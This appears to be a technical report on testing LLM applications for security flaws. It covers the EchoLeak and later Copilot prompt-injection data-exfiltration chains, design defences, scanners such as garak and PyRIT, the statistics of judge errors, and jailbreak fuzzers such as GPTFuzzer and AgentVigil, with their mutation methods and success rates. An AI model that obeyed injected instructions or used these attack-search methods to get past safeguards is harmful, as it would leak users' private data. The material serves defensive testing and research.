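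Whether an output does harm depends on who receives it. Copilot is right to tell an employee the price in a confidential offer when asked, but the same price is leaked if the browser sends it to a stranger as part of a web address. A program that searches answers for confidential material will therefore flag good answers. Ravia calls what went wrong an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Detecting one requires knowing where each piece of text came from and where the output will go, and neither can be determined from the wording of the answer.

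A tester can work around part of this by planting a unique string, as with the help-desk tickets, and watching for it at a server outside the company instead of in the answer. If the string arrives there, data has leaked, whatever the answer looked like. Web scanners already use outside servers this way to detect request forgery. However, the tester still needs an email whose instructions the model will follow, and a conventional scanner cannot write one.

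### The comparison with SQL injection

The CVE record lists EchoLeak under a general injection category, defined as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text passed to another component. The category suits SQL injection, in which a quotation mark can end a value and begin a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix.

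Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. To look up tickets by an employee's name, the help-desk assistant's program would send the database a query with a placeholder and supply the name separately, instead of pasting the name into the query. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name to search for, even if it looks like a command.

David C explains that a language model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or try to detect injections. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out, because the model still has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. He is especially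 wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and he advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special rights for someone who lacks them. Copilot fits this description because it could read internal files that the sender of the email could not. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C believes that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. A language model may be a poor choice for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

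He presents this as likely rather than proven, and writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, though a future kind of model might separate instructions from data internally. By his account, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears the same pattern as companies add language models to most of their software.

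### Separating trusted from untrusted data by design

Some researchers reply that the model does not have to make the distinction if the software around it does. David C agrees with much of this. He recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He points to two 2025 papers on such designs, one by researchers at Google and ETH.

He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison, who commented on EchoLeak, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. In the help-desk assistant, once a supplier's manual was in the model's input, the program would refuse any request to use the ticket database until the model finished its answer. Text in the manual could still make the assistant recommend a brand of toner, but no wording could make it retrieve anyone's tickets.

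Willison describes a dangerous combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. EchoLeak needed all three, and Microsoft had tried to block the third with its link filter and content security policy.

Keeping outside text separate from private data would make Copilot less useful. An employee may want it to compare a supplier's emailed offer with the internal budget, which requires both in the same answer. Reddy and Gujral suggest using internal sources by default and including outside ones only when the user asks, and they accept that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. They write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if emails from unknown senders never contributed to answers about internal projects. Yet in their table of defences, they list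 this default as unable to stop the final leak, perhaps because a user could still choose to include the email.

The same table lists four measures that would stop the leak: lists of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that loads only approved images, and human approval. Three of the four are ordinary web controls. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so the table records their expectations. The content security policy has to be stricter than the one Microsoft had, which the attack bypassed through a permitted site.

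Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything between them. This relies on the model to follow the rule, and David C includes such tags among the measures that only make an attack harder. A program that withholds the database tool works even if the model is completely deceived. A tester can also check the program with conventional methods, by putting an outside document into the input, sending a request for a colleague's ticket straight to the program, and confirming that the program refuses.

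### After the patch

Microsoft's fix blocked this attack chain for every customer at once. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content. The fix did not stop Copilot from obeying text in an email, as several flaws from 2026 show.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824, in Copilot's enterprise search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain of one AI-specific flaw and two classic web bugs. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained instructions that Copilot received as if the victim had typed them as a search. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the page displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so the browser requested an image before the output filter had run. Bing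 then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and knew of no malicious use. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301, another chain Varonis found in Copilot.

The closest successor is ReLeak, which the team behind EchoLeak published on 3 December 2026. The team now works as Cato AI Labs, after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that this time the researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them. They again started from an email that needed no click, and again got past Microsoft's injection classifier. They found three ways out for the data:

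- Bing fetched an image address that contained it.
- Copilot created a document with such an address inside, and Microsoft's background services later opened the address.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server, although the environment in which the code ran was supposed to have no access to the network.

The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Cato knew of no affected customers. Only CVE-2026-78501, the code-execution route, had a full public record when Infosecurity Magazine reported on the flaws. Microsoft rated its severity 8.6. The researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Their company has an interest in that conclusion, since Ravia's account of EchoLeak also promotes protective software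 his team developed. However, the patches support the finding that the weakness remained.

Conventional testing could have found parts of these chains too. A test program that tries to open a network connection from the code environment would show whether the isolation works, without using an email or a language model. EchoLeak used a trusted Microsoft service in Teams that fetched an address on request, and SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak chains later used one in Bing. After EchoLeak, a security team could have listed every site that Copilot's policy permitted and tested each for the same behaviour. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025.

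Replaying the original EchoLeak email after each update would confirm that the 2025 fix still works. This test would probably not have revealed any of the ReLeak chains, because the email tries to send data out through a route that Microsoft had already blocked.

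## garak and other scanners that run lists of known attacks

Replaying the EchoLeak email checks only one repair, but a program can just as easily replay thousands of old attacks on a model. This is the main use of garak, a free tool from NVIDIA. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare the tool to Nmap, which sends packets to a network and uses the answers to identify the computers and services there. garak similarly sends prompts to a model and examines its replies. Most of its attacks are static, and many come from published research or from jailbreaks that users shared online.

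### One probe from prompt to report

garak has four main kinds of component: generators, probes, detectors and buffs. Suppose the company wants to know whether its help-desk assistant recommends software libraries that do not exist. An attacker who notices such an invented name can publish malware under it and wait for employees to install it. The probe for this fault needs no harmful text, only ordinary requests for code.

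1. The tester chooses a generator, which is anything that returns text when garak sends it text. Connecting to the assistant's own interface includes its input filter and system prompt in the test. Connecting to the underlying model leaves them out.
2. The probe supplies the prompts. Suppose it holds 20 requests, such as "Write a Python script that checks which printers are out of toner".
3. A buff, if the tester has switched one on, alters the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them or changing them to lower case. It does this before garak sends them, so it cannot react to the replies.
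4. garak sends each prompt several times. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool's project page, gives ten as the default, which makes 200 replies here.
5. A detector, garak's judge, scores every reply. For this probe it looks up the recommended libraries in PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages.
6. garak writes a report. If 12 replies name a library that is not in the catalogue, the report marks the probe as failed, with a failure rate of 6%.

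A test with one bad reply in 200 would also be marked "FAIL", so the failure rate is more informative than the mark. A log records every prompt and reply with the detector's score, and a separate "hit log" records only the failures. A summary page can group the results under headings such as OWASP's ten main risks. Derczynski and colleagues warn that changing the grouping changes the headline results for the same scan.

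This detector is unusually dependable because it checks a fact, but it will still accept an invented name that an attacker has already registered. Many other detectors search for keywords. The detector for one family of role-play jailbreaks looks for phrases that the model is instructed to use, but a model can comply without using them or repeat them while declining. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors share the weakness of signatures in conventional security, since each one recognises a single known problem. Garak therefore uses trained classifiers to detect toxic language and misleading claims.

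A tester can check some detectors for false positives without a model, because garak includes a dummy generator that repeats each prompt back. If a detector flags that output, the attack's wording triggered it, and it may also flag a real model's refusal that quotes the attack.

### PyRIT holds a conversation

Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) can use an attacker model instead of a stored list of attacks. The tester gives the attacker model a goal, such as getting the help-desk assistant to write a birthday poem. The attacker model sends the assistant a message, and a judge, also a language model, checks whether the reply contains a poem. If it does, PyRIT records a success and stops. Otherwise the attacker model tries again until it succeeds or the conversation reaches a set limit. PyRIT can also send single messages without a conversation.

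The judge has more influence here than in garak because its verdict on each reply determines whether the conversation continues. A single false alarm ends the conversation with a false success, and a false alarm becomes more likely the longer the conversation runs.

Testers write the instructions for both the attacker model and the judge, and can ask the judge for a yes or no, a mark from 1 to 5, or a score between 0 and 1. Brokman and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instructions could change the results considerably, even when every wording was well written. The version they tried produced no formal report, but it kept the conversation and the judge's explanation, so a person could check the verdict.

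### Fujitsu's comparison of four tools

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu chose garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval from 15 candidates. Giskard combines stored attacks with generated ones and checks some replies against written requirements for the assistant being tested. CyberSecEval, from Meta, mainly tests models that write code. It gives the model either the ten lines before a known insecure passage or a description of the passage, then uses static-analysis rules, as a conventional code scanner does, to check whether the model reproduces the mistake.

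The team ran about 5,000 prompts against four models: Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The results are now out of date, because the makers of all four models have since released newer ones and the garak they tested was based on version 0.9.0.14, released in July 2024 according to piwheels' *garak*, a list of the package's releases.

Each tool's own judge determined its success rates. To find out how often the judges were wrong, the team labelled 1,045 replies by hand. They report the mistakes as a "margin of error" without giving a formula, but it appears to be the share of labelled replies that the judge got wrong. The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the four models.

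| Tool | Attacks | Prompts | Reported success rate | Judge's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak, single message | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT | Conversation | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
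| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

Gradient-based attacks add a string of characters computed from a model's internal workings. Context-and-continuation attacks are designed to get the model to complete biased, false or otherwise unwanted text.

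The smallest errors in the last column cannot be shares of the labelled replies. The team labelled 60 gradient-based attacks, so a single mistake would be 1.7%, far above the printed 0.05%. Some entries may be fractions with a percent sign added, in which case 0.2% would mean 20%. This affects the ranking of the judges. Brokman and colleagues call PyRIT's the most reliable, and the simple average of its printed errors is lower than Giskard's, at 8.1% compared with 8.8%. If every entry below 1% is really a fraction, the averages become 12.3% for PyRIT and 11.2% for Giskard, which makes Giskard's the lower of the two.

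Both kinds of judge made mistakes. Some string-matching judges failed on small changes in punctuation. In one case, a language-model judge checked the reply for a particular safety mechanism and missed that the target had avoided the attack altogether. The team excluded replies without a clear outcome, so the judges probably make more mistakes in ordinary use, where unclear replies must also be classified.

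### What the 37% figure measures

The study is best known for finding that scanners misclassify up to 37% of successful attacks, meaning that the judge records them as failures. This is the worst result in the study, and the paper links it to garak's highest margin of error, 26.4% for context-and-continuation attacks on Command R. The 37% figure is therefore not the scanners' overall error rate or the share of their findings that are false.

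The figure also rests on few replies. The team labelled 90 of garak's context-and-continuation attacks, all from two families of probes. If they divided these evenly among the four models, about 22 targeted Command R. If half of those 22 really succeeded, each missed success would add nine percentage points to the figure. The study is good evidence that the judges of 2024 missed many successful attacks, but the exact share is uncertain.

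### How judge errors distort a success rate

A judge can miss real successes, and it can flag attacks that failed. Let p be the share of attacks that really succeed, s the share of those successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. The tool then reports a success rate of

p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose garak sends the help-desk assistant 1,000 attacks, with p = 10%, s = 80% and f = 5%. Of the 100 attacks that work, the judge catches 80. Of the 900 that fail, it flags 45. The report shows 125 successes, or 12.5%, and 45 of them, or 36%, are false. Meanwhile 20 real successes are missing from the report. (The 36% is a share of the findings. Fujitsu's 37% is a share of the real successes, 1 − s in this notation.)

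The distortion grows as the target improves. If the company repairs the assistant so that only 1% of attacks succeed, the same judge reports 5.75%, and 86% of its findings are false. The reported rate falls by only about half when the real rate falls by 90%. With a perfect assistant, the reported rate would still be 5%.

If the tester knows s and f, the formula also works in reverse:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

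For the first scan this gives (12.5% − 5%) / 75% = 10%. The company has to estimate s and f for its own assistant by labelling a sample of replies by hand. For a scan of this size, it is simpler to read all 125 findings and a random sample of the 875 replies that passed. Reading the findings shows how many are real successes, and the sample gives an estimate of how many successes the judge missed. The evaluation of AgentFuzz used the same kind of sample to look for flaws the tool had missed.

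### Comparing rates from different tools

In the Fujitsu study, jailbreaks on GPT-4o succeeded 55% of the time with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. These rates are not directly comparable, because the tools sent different attacks with different goals and each used its own judge. They therefore cannot support the conclusion by Brokman and colleagues that tools built around static attacks are clearly more effective.

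According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of rates is fair only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

Many comparisons fail the first condition because they count attempts differently. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. With its own method, the study collected 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick one, and counted the request as a success if that reply was harmful. The rival got one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, without any jailbreak, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.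 The same problem can arise with garak's ten replies per prompt, depending on whether the tester counts replies or prompts.

The attacks themselves may also fail to measure what they should. One widely cited set contains 160 supposedly harmful requests, and one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in its political activities category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A model that answers such requests will look vulnerable even if it follows its developer's rules.

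Two models' attack success rates may not be comparable even when the attacks and the judge are the same, because the judge may make different mistakes on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports a success rate of 60% for one model and 46% for the other. By the formula above, the judge must catch 90% of successes and wrongly flag 30% of failures on the first model, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

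Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real experiment in which a judge that followed fixed rules put the attack success rate at 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. An older model, Claude 2.1, gave safe answers in an unusual way that both judges often mistook for harm. Errors can also depend on the type of attack. Jailbreaks that add strings of nonsense characters may confuse a model into giving answers that look harmful but aren't, and common judges count some of these as successes. The paper therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each kind of attack, which studies rarely do.

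A confirmed failure, such as the help-desk assistant revealing a colleague's ticket during a scan, is real even if the scan's success rate is unreliable.

Shared definitions would help with the first condition. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) covers Model Risk Bench, a free suite of common risk definitions and evaluations released in December. An index that compares models already uses the suite's list of risks. The index also tests legitimate requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The judge can still make mistakes with common definitions, so a user still needs to know s and f for each model.

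### Adaptive features added since 2024

The difference between the tools has narrowed since Fujitsu's test. In 2024 garak already had an experimental adaptive probe, in which a small model talks to the target and tries to provoke toxic replies. NVIDIA still describes it as a prototype on the project page for version 0.15.0. Cankurt's review *Garak*, updated in May 2026, lists two new probes in that version, one for the tools an agent can use and one called GOAT that holds a conversation.

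GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, is based on research by Meta. After each reply, the attacker model notes what it observes, reasons about it, chooses a strategy and writes the next message. The target receives only the messages. garak's reference documentation recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, because one model in several roles may miss successful attacks. Promptfoo, a testing tool that OpenAI has bought, also has a version of GOAT. Sauter explains in *Introducing GOAT* that single-message jailbreaks work for simpler cases but conversational systems need more elaborate attacks.

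According to Giskard's *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming*, the free version of its scanner has nine static detectors. The paid version has more than 40 probes, and its agents adapt their attacks during a conversation.

In August 2026, NVIDIA presented AgentBreaker, a scanner for AI agents. According to SC Media's *Open-source tool makes red teaming AI agents up to 125x cheaper* (2026), the scanner first asks the agent in several separate conversations which tools it has and what they can do. It then looks for weaknesses and uses several attacker models to try to exploit them. After each failure, it adapts, with other models suggesting what to try next. NVIDIA's researchers claim that a small model they trained for the task costs 75 to 125 times less per run than a leading commercial one.

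Their results also show why a success rate needs a definition. With Gemini 3.2 Pro as the attacker, they reported an "exploit success rate" of 60.4% and an "attack success rate" of 14%. A buyer could not meaningfully compare the first figure with another vendor's attack success rate.

A tool's name no longer shows whether a test was static or adaptive. A company that receives a garak report from a supplier should ask for the version, the probes and detectors used, and the number of replies per prompt.

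### The case for fixed lists

Running stored attacks takes little compute because a static scan needs no attacker model and a keyword detector adds almost no processing. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, is written for teams that want to test a chatbot on hardware they already own.

A fixed list also makes it easier to compare two versions of one assistant. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the false alarms largely cancel out, and the difference between the two reported rates is the real difference multiplied by s − f. With s = 80% and f = 5%, a reported rise of three percentage points means a real rise of four. This doesn't hold if the judge handles the new version's writing style better or worse, so a company that changes models should estimate s and f again.

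Brokman and colleagues used garak to test guardrails around GPT-3.5. The model alone withstood 76.1% of the context-and-continuation attacks. Protective instructions raised this to 81.2%, rules for refusing unwanted topics to 92.6%, and checks on inputs and outputs to 95.4%. The first improvement is small enough that a change in the judge's errors could account for it. The larger improvements are more convincing, but they apply only to attacks on garak's list.

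Fixed lists are particularly good at catching old failures that return. A developer who rewrites the help-desk assistant's system prompt may accidentally delete the line that blocked last year's attack. A scan that sends the old attack several times after each change can expose the mistake, provided that the judge correctly flags a successful attack.

Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a way to keep a list of known attacks up to date. Mozilla pays researchers for new attacks on AI systems and turns their discoveries into probes for a free scanner built on garak, so any company can now run attacks that once took a skilled person to find. The first release had 179 community probes in 35 families, plus six from the bounty programme.

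The main drawback of a public list is that the people who build defences can read it too. Derczynski and colleagues point out that defenders can work to score well against known attacks without becoming any safer against new ones. Attacks are also published some time after they are discovered. Mozilla sells early access to nearly 500 probes that it has not yet made public, so companies that use only the free list test against older attacks.

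## GPTFuzzer: fuzzing applied to prompts

Developers can train a model to refuse the attacks on a public list, but a small change may be enough to make an old attack work again. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe a jailbreak that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next. When they added text at the beginning, it worked on both. Their tool, GPTFuzzer, automates such changes with fuzzing, a method borrowed from software testing.

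### Coverage-guided fuzzing

GPTFuzzer is modelled on AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a free fuzzer released in 2013 that tracks which code each input reaches. Suppose AFL is testing the program that reads suppliers' PDF files for the help-desk assistant. It takes a stored file, called a seed, changes a few bytes and runs the program on the result. It saves files that crash the program as findings, adds files that reach new code to its pool of seeds, and discards the rest.

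AFL keeps files that reach new code even if they don't cause a crash, so it can make progress before it finds any bug. Suppose a crash requires a file with a table, a second table inside it, and a negative row count in the second table. If a random mutation has a one in a thousand chance of producing each of these, getting all three at once takes about a billion attempts. But a file with a single table already reaches new code, so AFL keeps it and builds on it. If AFL always works from the newest seed, it needs only about 3,000 attempts. In practice it also tries other seeds, although *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a paper on a later jailbreak fuzzer, explains that it gives priority to those that exercise unexplored paths.

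### What GPTFuzzer keeps and what it replaces

| Part of the fuzzer | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A file or other input | A jailbreak template with a gap for the forbidden request |
| Mutation | Random changes to the data | A rewrite by a language model |
| Run | The program processes the input | The target replies to the completed template |
| Sign of failure | A crash | A trained judge classifies the reply as a jailbreak |
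| Reason to keep an input that causes no failure | It reached new code | None |

Random changes to bytes would turn a sentence into nonsense, so GPTFuzzer has ChatGPT do the rewriting. There are five mutation operators:

- Generate writes a new template in the same style with different content.
- Crossover combines two templates.
- Expand adds text at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses the template.
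- Rephrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

The judge is RoBERTa, a small language model that Yu and colleagues trained on ChatGPT replies they had labelled by hand. It matched their labels on 96% of the 1,540 replies they held back for testing, compared with 92% for GPT-4. It classified those replies in 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half. Speed matters because the judge has to check every reply during the search.

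GPTFuzzer has no equivalent of the new code that AFL looks for. When it tries templates on a single request, it discards those that almost worked along with those that failed completely. Trying each template on 100 requests gives it more information, because it then scores the template by the share of requests that succeed and keeps any template that succeeds at least once. But if the target refuses every request, every template scores zero and the search has nothing to guide it.

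### Choosing the next seed

GPTFuzzer has to divide its attempts between seeds that have worked and seeds it has hardly tried. One of the methods Yu and colleagues tested is a standard formula called the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each seed the score

r̄ + c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1)).

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward, n is the number of times GPTFuzzer has chosen it, N is the total number of iterations, and c is a constant. The first term raises the score of seeds with a good record, and the second raises the score of seeds with few tries. GPTFuzzer picks the seed with the highest score.

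Take seed A with 3 successes in 10 tries and seed B with 1 success in 2 tries, so that N is 12, and let c be 1:

- A scores 0.3 + √(2 ln 12 / 11) = 0.3 + 0.67 = 0.97.
- B scores 0.5 + √(2 ln 12 / 3) = 0.5 + 1.29 = 1.79.

GPTFuzzer picks B, which scores higher on both terms. If B then fails twice, its success rate falls to 1 in 4, below A's. B still has the higher overall score, 1.28 to 0.99, because four tries are weak evidence. A overtakes B only after B's fifth failure in a row, by 1.02 to 0.98.

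UCB can spend too long on the descendants of one early success. Yu and colleagues therefore developed MCTS-Explore, which arranges the templates in a tree, with each rewrite below the template it came from. The search starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score. At each step it has a fixed chance of stopping and using the template it has reached, so it can also select older templates. To discourage the search from following a single line of descent, MCTS-Explore also gives less reward for successes further down the tree, though never less than a set minimum.

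### Results on the models of 2023

Yu and colleagues started from 77 templates that people had written and shared online. On ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, the best template already worked for 99 of 100 harmful requests, which left little for a fuzzer to improve. Llama-2-7B-Chat was a harder target, where the best template worked for 20 requests and no template worked for 46.

With a budget of 50,000 queries, GPTFuzzer found a template that worked for 60 of the 100 requests on Llama 2. With the same budget, choosing seeds at random gave 37, and choosing them with UCB gave 55. Mass rewriting and testing therefore account for 17 points of the 40-point improvement over the best human template, and better seed selection accounts for the other 23. However, these figures come from the same requests that guided the search. The budget was also enough to test about 500 new templates, so the improvement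 is measured between the best of several hundred generated templates and the best of 77 human ones.

In another experiment, GPTFuzzer attacked the 46 resistant requests one at a time, with up to 500 queries for each. Starting from the five best human templates, it succeeded on all 46 after an average of 22 queries. Starting from the 47 templates that had failed on every request, it succeeded on 21 of the 46.

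False alarms must have been much rarer on Llama 2 than on ChatGPT, where the judge had wrongly flagged 2.7% of failed attacks. At that rate, almost every search would have ended in a false success before its 500th query, but 25 of the searches from the failed templates ran to the end without a flag.

Finally, the team used 80,000 queries to search for templates that worked on ChatGPT and two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, then tried the best five on new requests and other models. More than 90% of requests succeeded with at least one of the five on Claude 2, and more than 60% did on GPT-4 and Google's Bard. GPTFuzzer did better than the human templates, Masterkey (which rewrites a template without feedback) and a method that computes attack strings from a model's internals. Masterkey did about as well as the human templates, which suggests that rewriting alone adds little, but it produced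 only five rewrites.

All of these models have long been superseded. More recently, *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM-Fuzzer, which uses the same tree search, on five open models. LLM-Fuzzer found a working template for 93% to 100% of requests on three of them, 49% on Google's Gemma 4 E4B and 48% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Without mutation, the seed templates worked for only 4% of requests on Gemma and 0% on GPT-OSS-20B. Fuzzing can therefore still turn failed templates into successful ones, at least on small models. Each success on GPT-OSS-20B took about 300 replies on average.

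### TurboFuzzLLM: fewer queries for each success

In *TurboFuzzLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services tried to reduce the number of queries GPTFuzzer needs. They gave GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM 4,000 queries each to get GPT-4o to comply with 200 harmful requests. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% of the requests, averaging 73 queries per success, and TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98%, averaging 20. Both tools used the same judge and the same model for rewriting.

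TurboFuzzLLM's most important change was to drop bad templates early. Trying one template on all 200 requests uses 5% of the budget. TurboFuzzLLM drops a template after 20 failures in a row, which uses only 0.5%. Without this rule, its success rate fell from 98% to 31%.

TurboFuzzLLM also adds five new mutations. Two are fixed edits that make a refusal less likely, and the other three have a language model add text at the end or imitate changes that worked earlier in the search. Without the new mutations, the success rate was 54%. One learned rule chooses the template, and another chooses the mutation based on how well each has worked on descendants of the same original template. Without these two rules, the success rate was 76%.

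With 20,000 queries GPTFuzzer reached 69%, so its 28% partly reflects the small budget.

Goel and colleagues also trained a defence by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 7B on 1,171 successful attacks paired with safe replies. TurboFuzzLLM's success rate against the model fell from 100% to 26%. But the training attacks included the requests used to retest the model, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist new requests.

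### AgentVigil: planting content for agents to read

GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM send their attacks as user messages. AgentVigil (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) instead fuzzes indirect prompt injections, which it plants in places such as emails and product reviews.

AgentVigil uses GPTFuzzer's five mutation operators and a similar tree search. It scores a text by the share of tasks on which the attack succeeds, and adds a bonus for tasks on which no earlier text had succeeded. Without the bonus, the search could keep producing texts that all succeed on the same easy tasks.

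The team tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work with email, calendars and files. AgentDojo checks afterwards whether the attacker achieved their goal, for example whether an email went to an outsider. Like AgentFuzz's check inside the program, this doesn't need a judge to interpret a reply.

The benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of tasks against an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini. AgentVigil's starting seeds succeeded on 63%, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71%, so most of the improvement came from better seeds. On tasks that AgentVigil had not used during fuzzing, its five best texts together succeeded on 65%, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks.

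The texts did not work well on every other model. On the same unseen tasks, they succeeded less often than the handwritten attacks on GPT-4o (19% compared with 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% compared with 8%). A simple defence that repeats the user's instructions after each tool call reduced AgentVigil's success rate from 71% to 12%. On a second benchmark, with web agents running on GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 70% in the body of their paper and 60% in its tables, compared with 36% for handwritten attacks.

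### What a fuzzer can report when it finds nothing

Wang and colleagues define "coverage" as the share of tasks that AgentVigil has broken, so a run that breaks no task has zero coverage, however many attacks it included. In software testing, coverage does not depend on finding bugs. If AFL finds no crash in the PDF reader, it can still report that its test files ran 70% of the code, and a tester can see which functions remain untested.

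A fuzzer can also estimate how much is left to discover. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through a program as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will find a new one. It uses the Good-Turing estimator, which in its simplest form divides the number of paths reached only once by the total number of inputs. If there are five such paths after 100,000 inputs, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using such estimates to measure the residual risk from attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

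Code coverage is of little use for testing a language model, because nearly every prompt runs the same code on the same stored numbers. It remains useful when the model only writes the tests. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) describes a fuzzer that has a language model write programs to test compilers and favours programs that reach new parts of the compiler's code.

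When a prompt fuzzer finds nothing, testers can report its seeds, mutation operators, number of queries and judge's error rates. They can also calculate an upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is about 0.6% (with 95% confidence) if 500 independent attempts all fail. But this limit applies only to the kind of prompts this fuzzer writes, and it assumes that attempts are independent, which successive mutations are not.

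A search can fail because of the templates it starts from, even when the model is vulnerable. In the Llama 2 experiment, 25 requests were still unsuccessful after 500 queries each when GPTFuzzer started from the failed templates, but all 25 succeeded when it started from the five best ones. Weak seeds can also make results level off early. When Wang and colleagues started AgentVigil from AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, it stopped improving after about four rounds, well below the level it reached with better seeds.

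Some researchers have looked for a substitute inside the model. Neuron coverage, developed for image classifiers, is the share of a network's units that a set of inputs activates above some threshold. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports clear differences in neuron coverage between normal and jailbreak queries. These differences may help detect attacks, but they do not show how many kinds of attack a test has tried.

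Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested whether neuron coverage measures respond to errors or just to new text. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added either altered copies that it still classified correctly or altered copies that it got wrong. On average, the misclassified copies increased coverage by only about 0.3% more than the correctly classified ones. On models of the type used in chatbots, one measure, which counts units pushed outside their normal range, rose by 21.6 percentage points with the correctly classified copies and 22.1 with the misclassified ones. Most of the measures did track the variety of the texts. The errors were misclassifications rather than jailbreaks, and the models included older ones such as BERT and Llama 2, but the result is a reason not to treat high neuron coverage as evidence of a thorough security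 test.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, use a narrower measure of coverage. They run a small set of harmful prompts through the model, extract the main directions in which its internal state varies, and measure how strongly a test set activates these directions, separately and in combination. Reworded duplicates and harmless prompts should not increase coverage, and Wei and colleagues report that their measures meet this requirement better than neuron coverage does. But the directions depend on the initial prompts, so if those prompts omit a kind of harm, the measures may not show that the test set omits it too.

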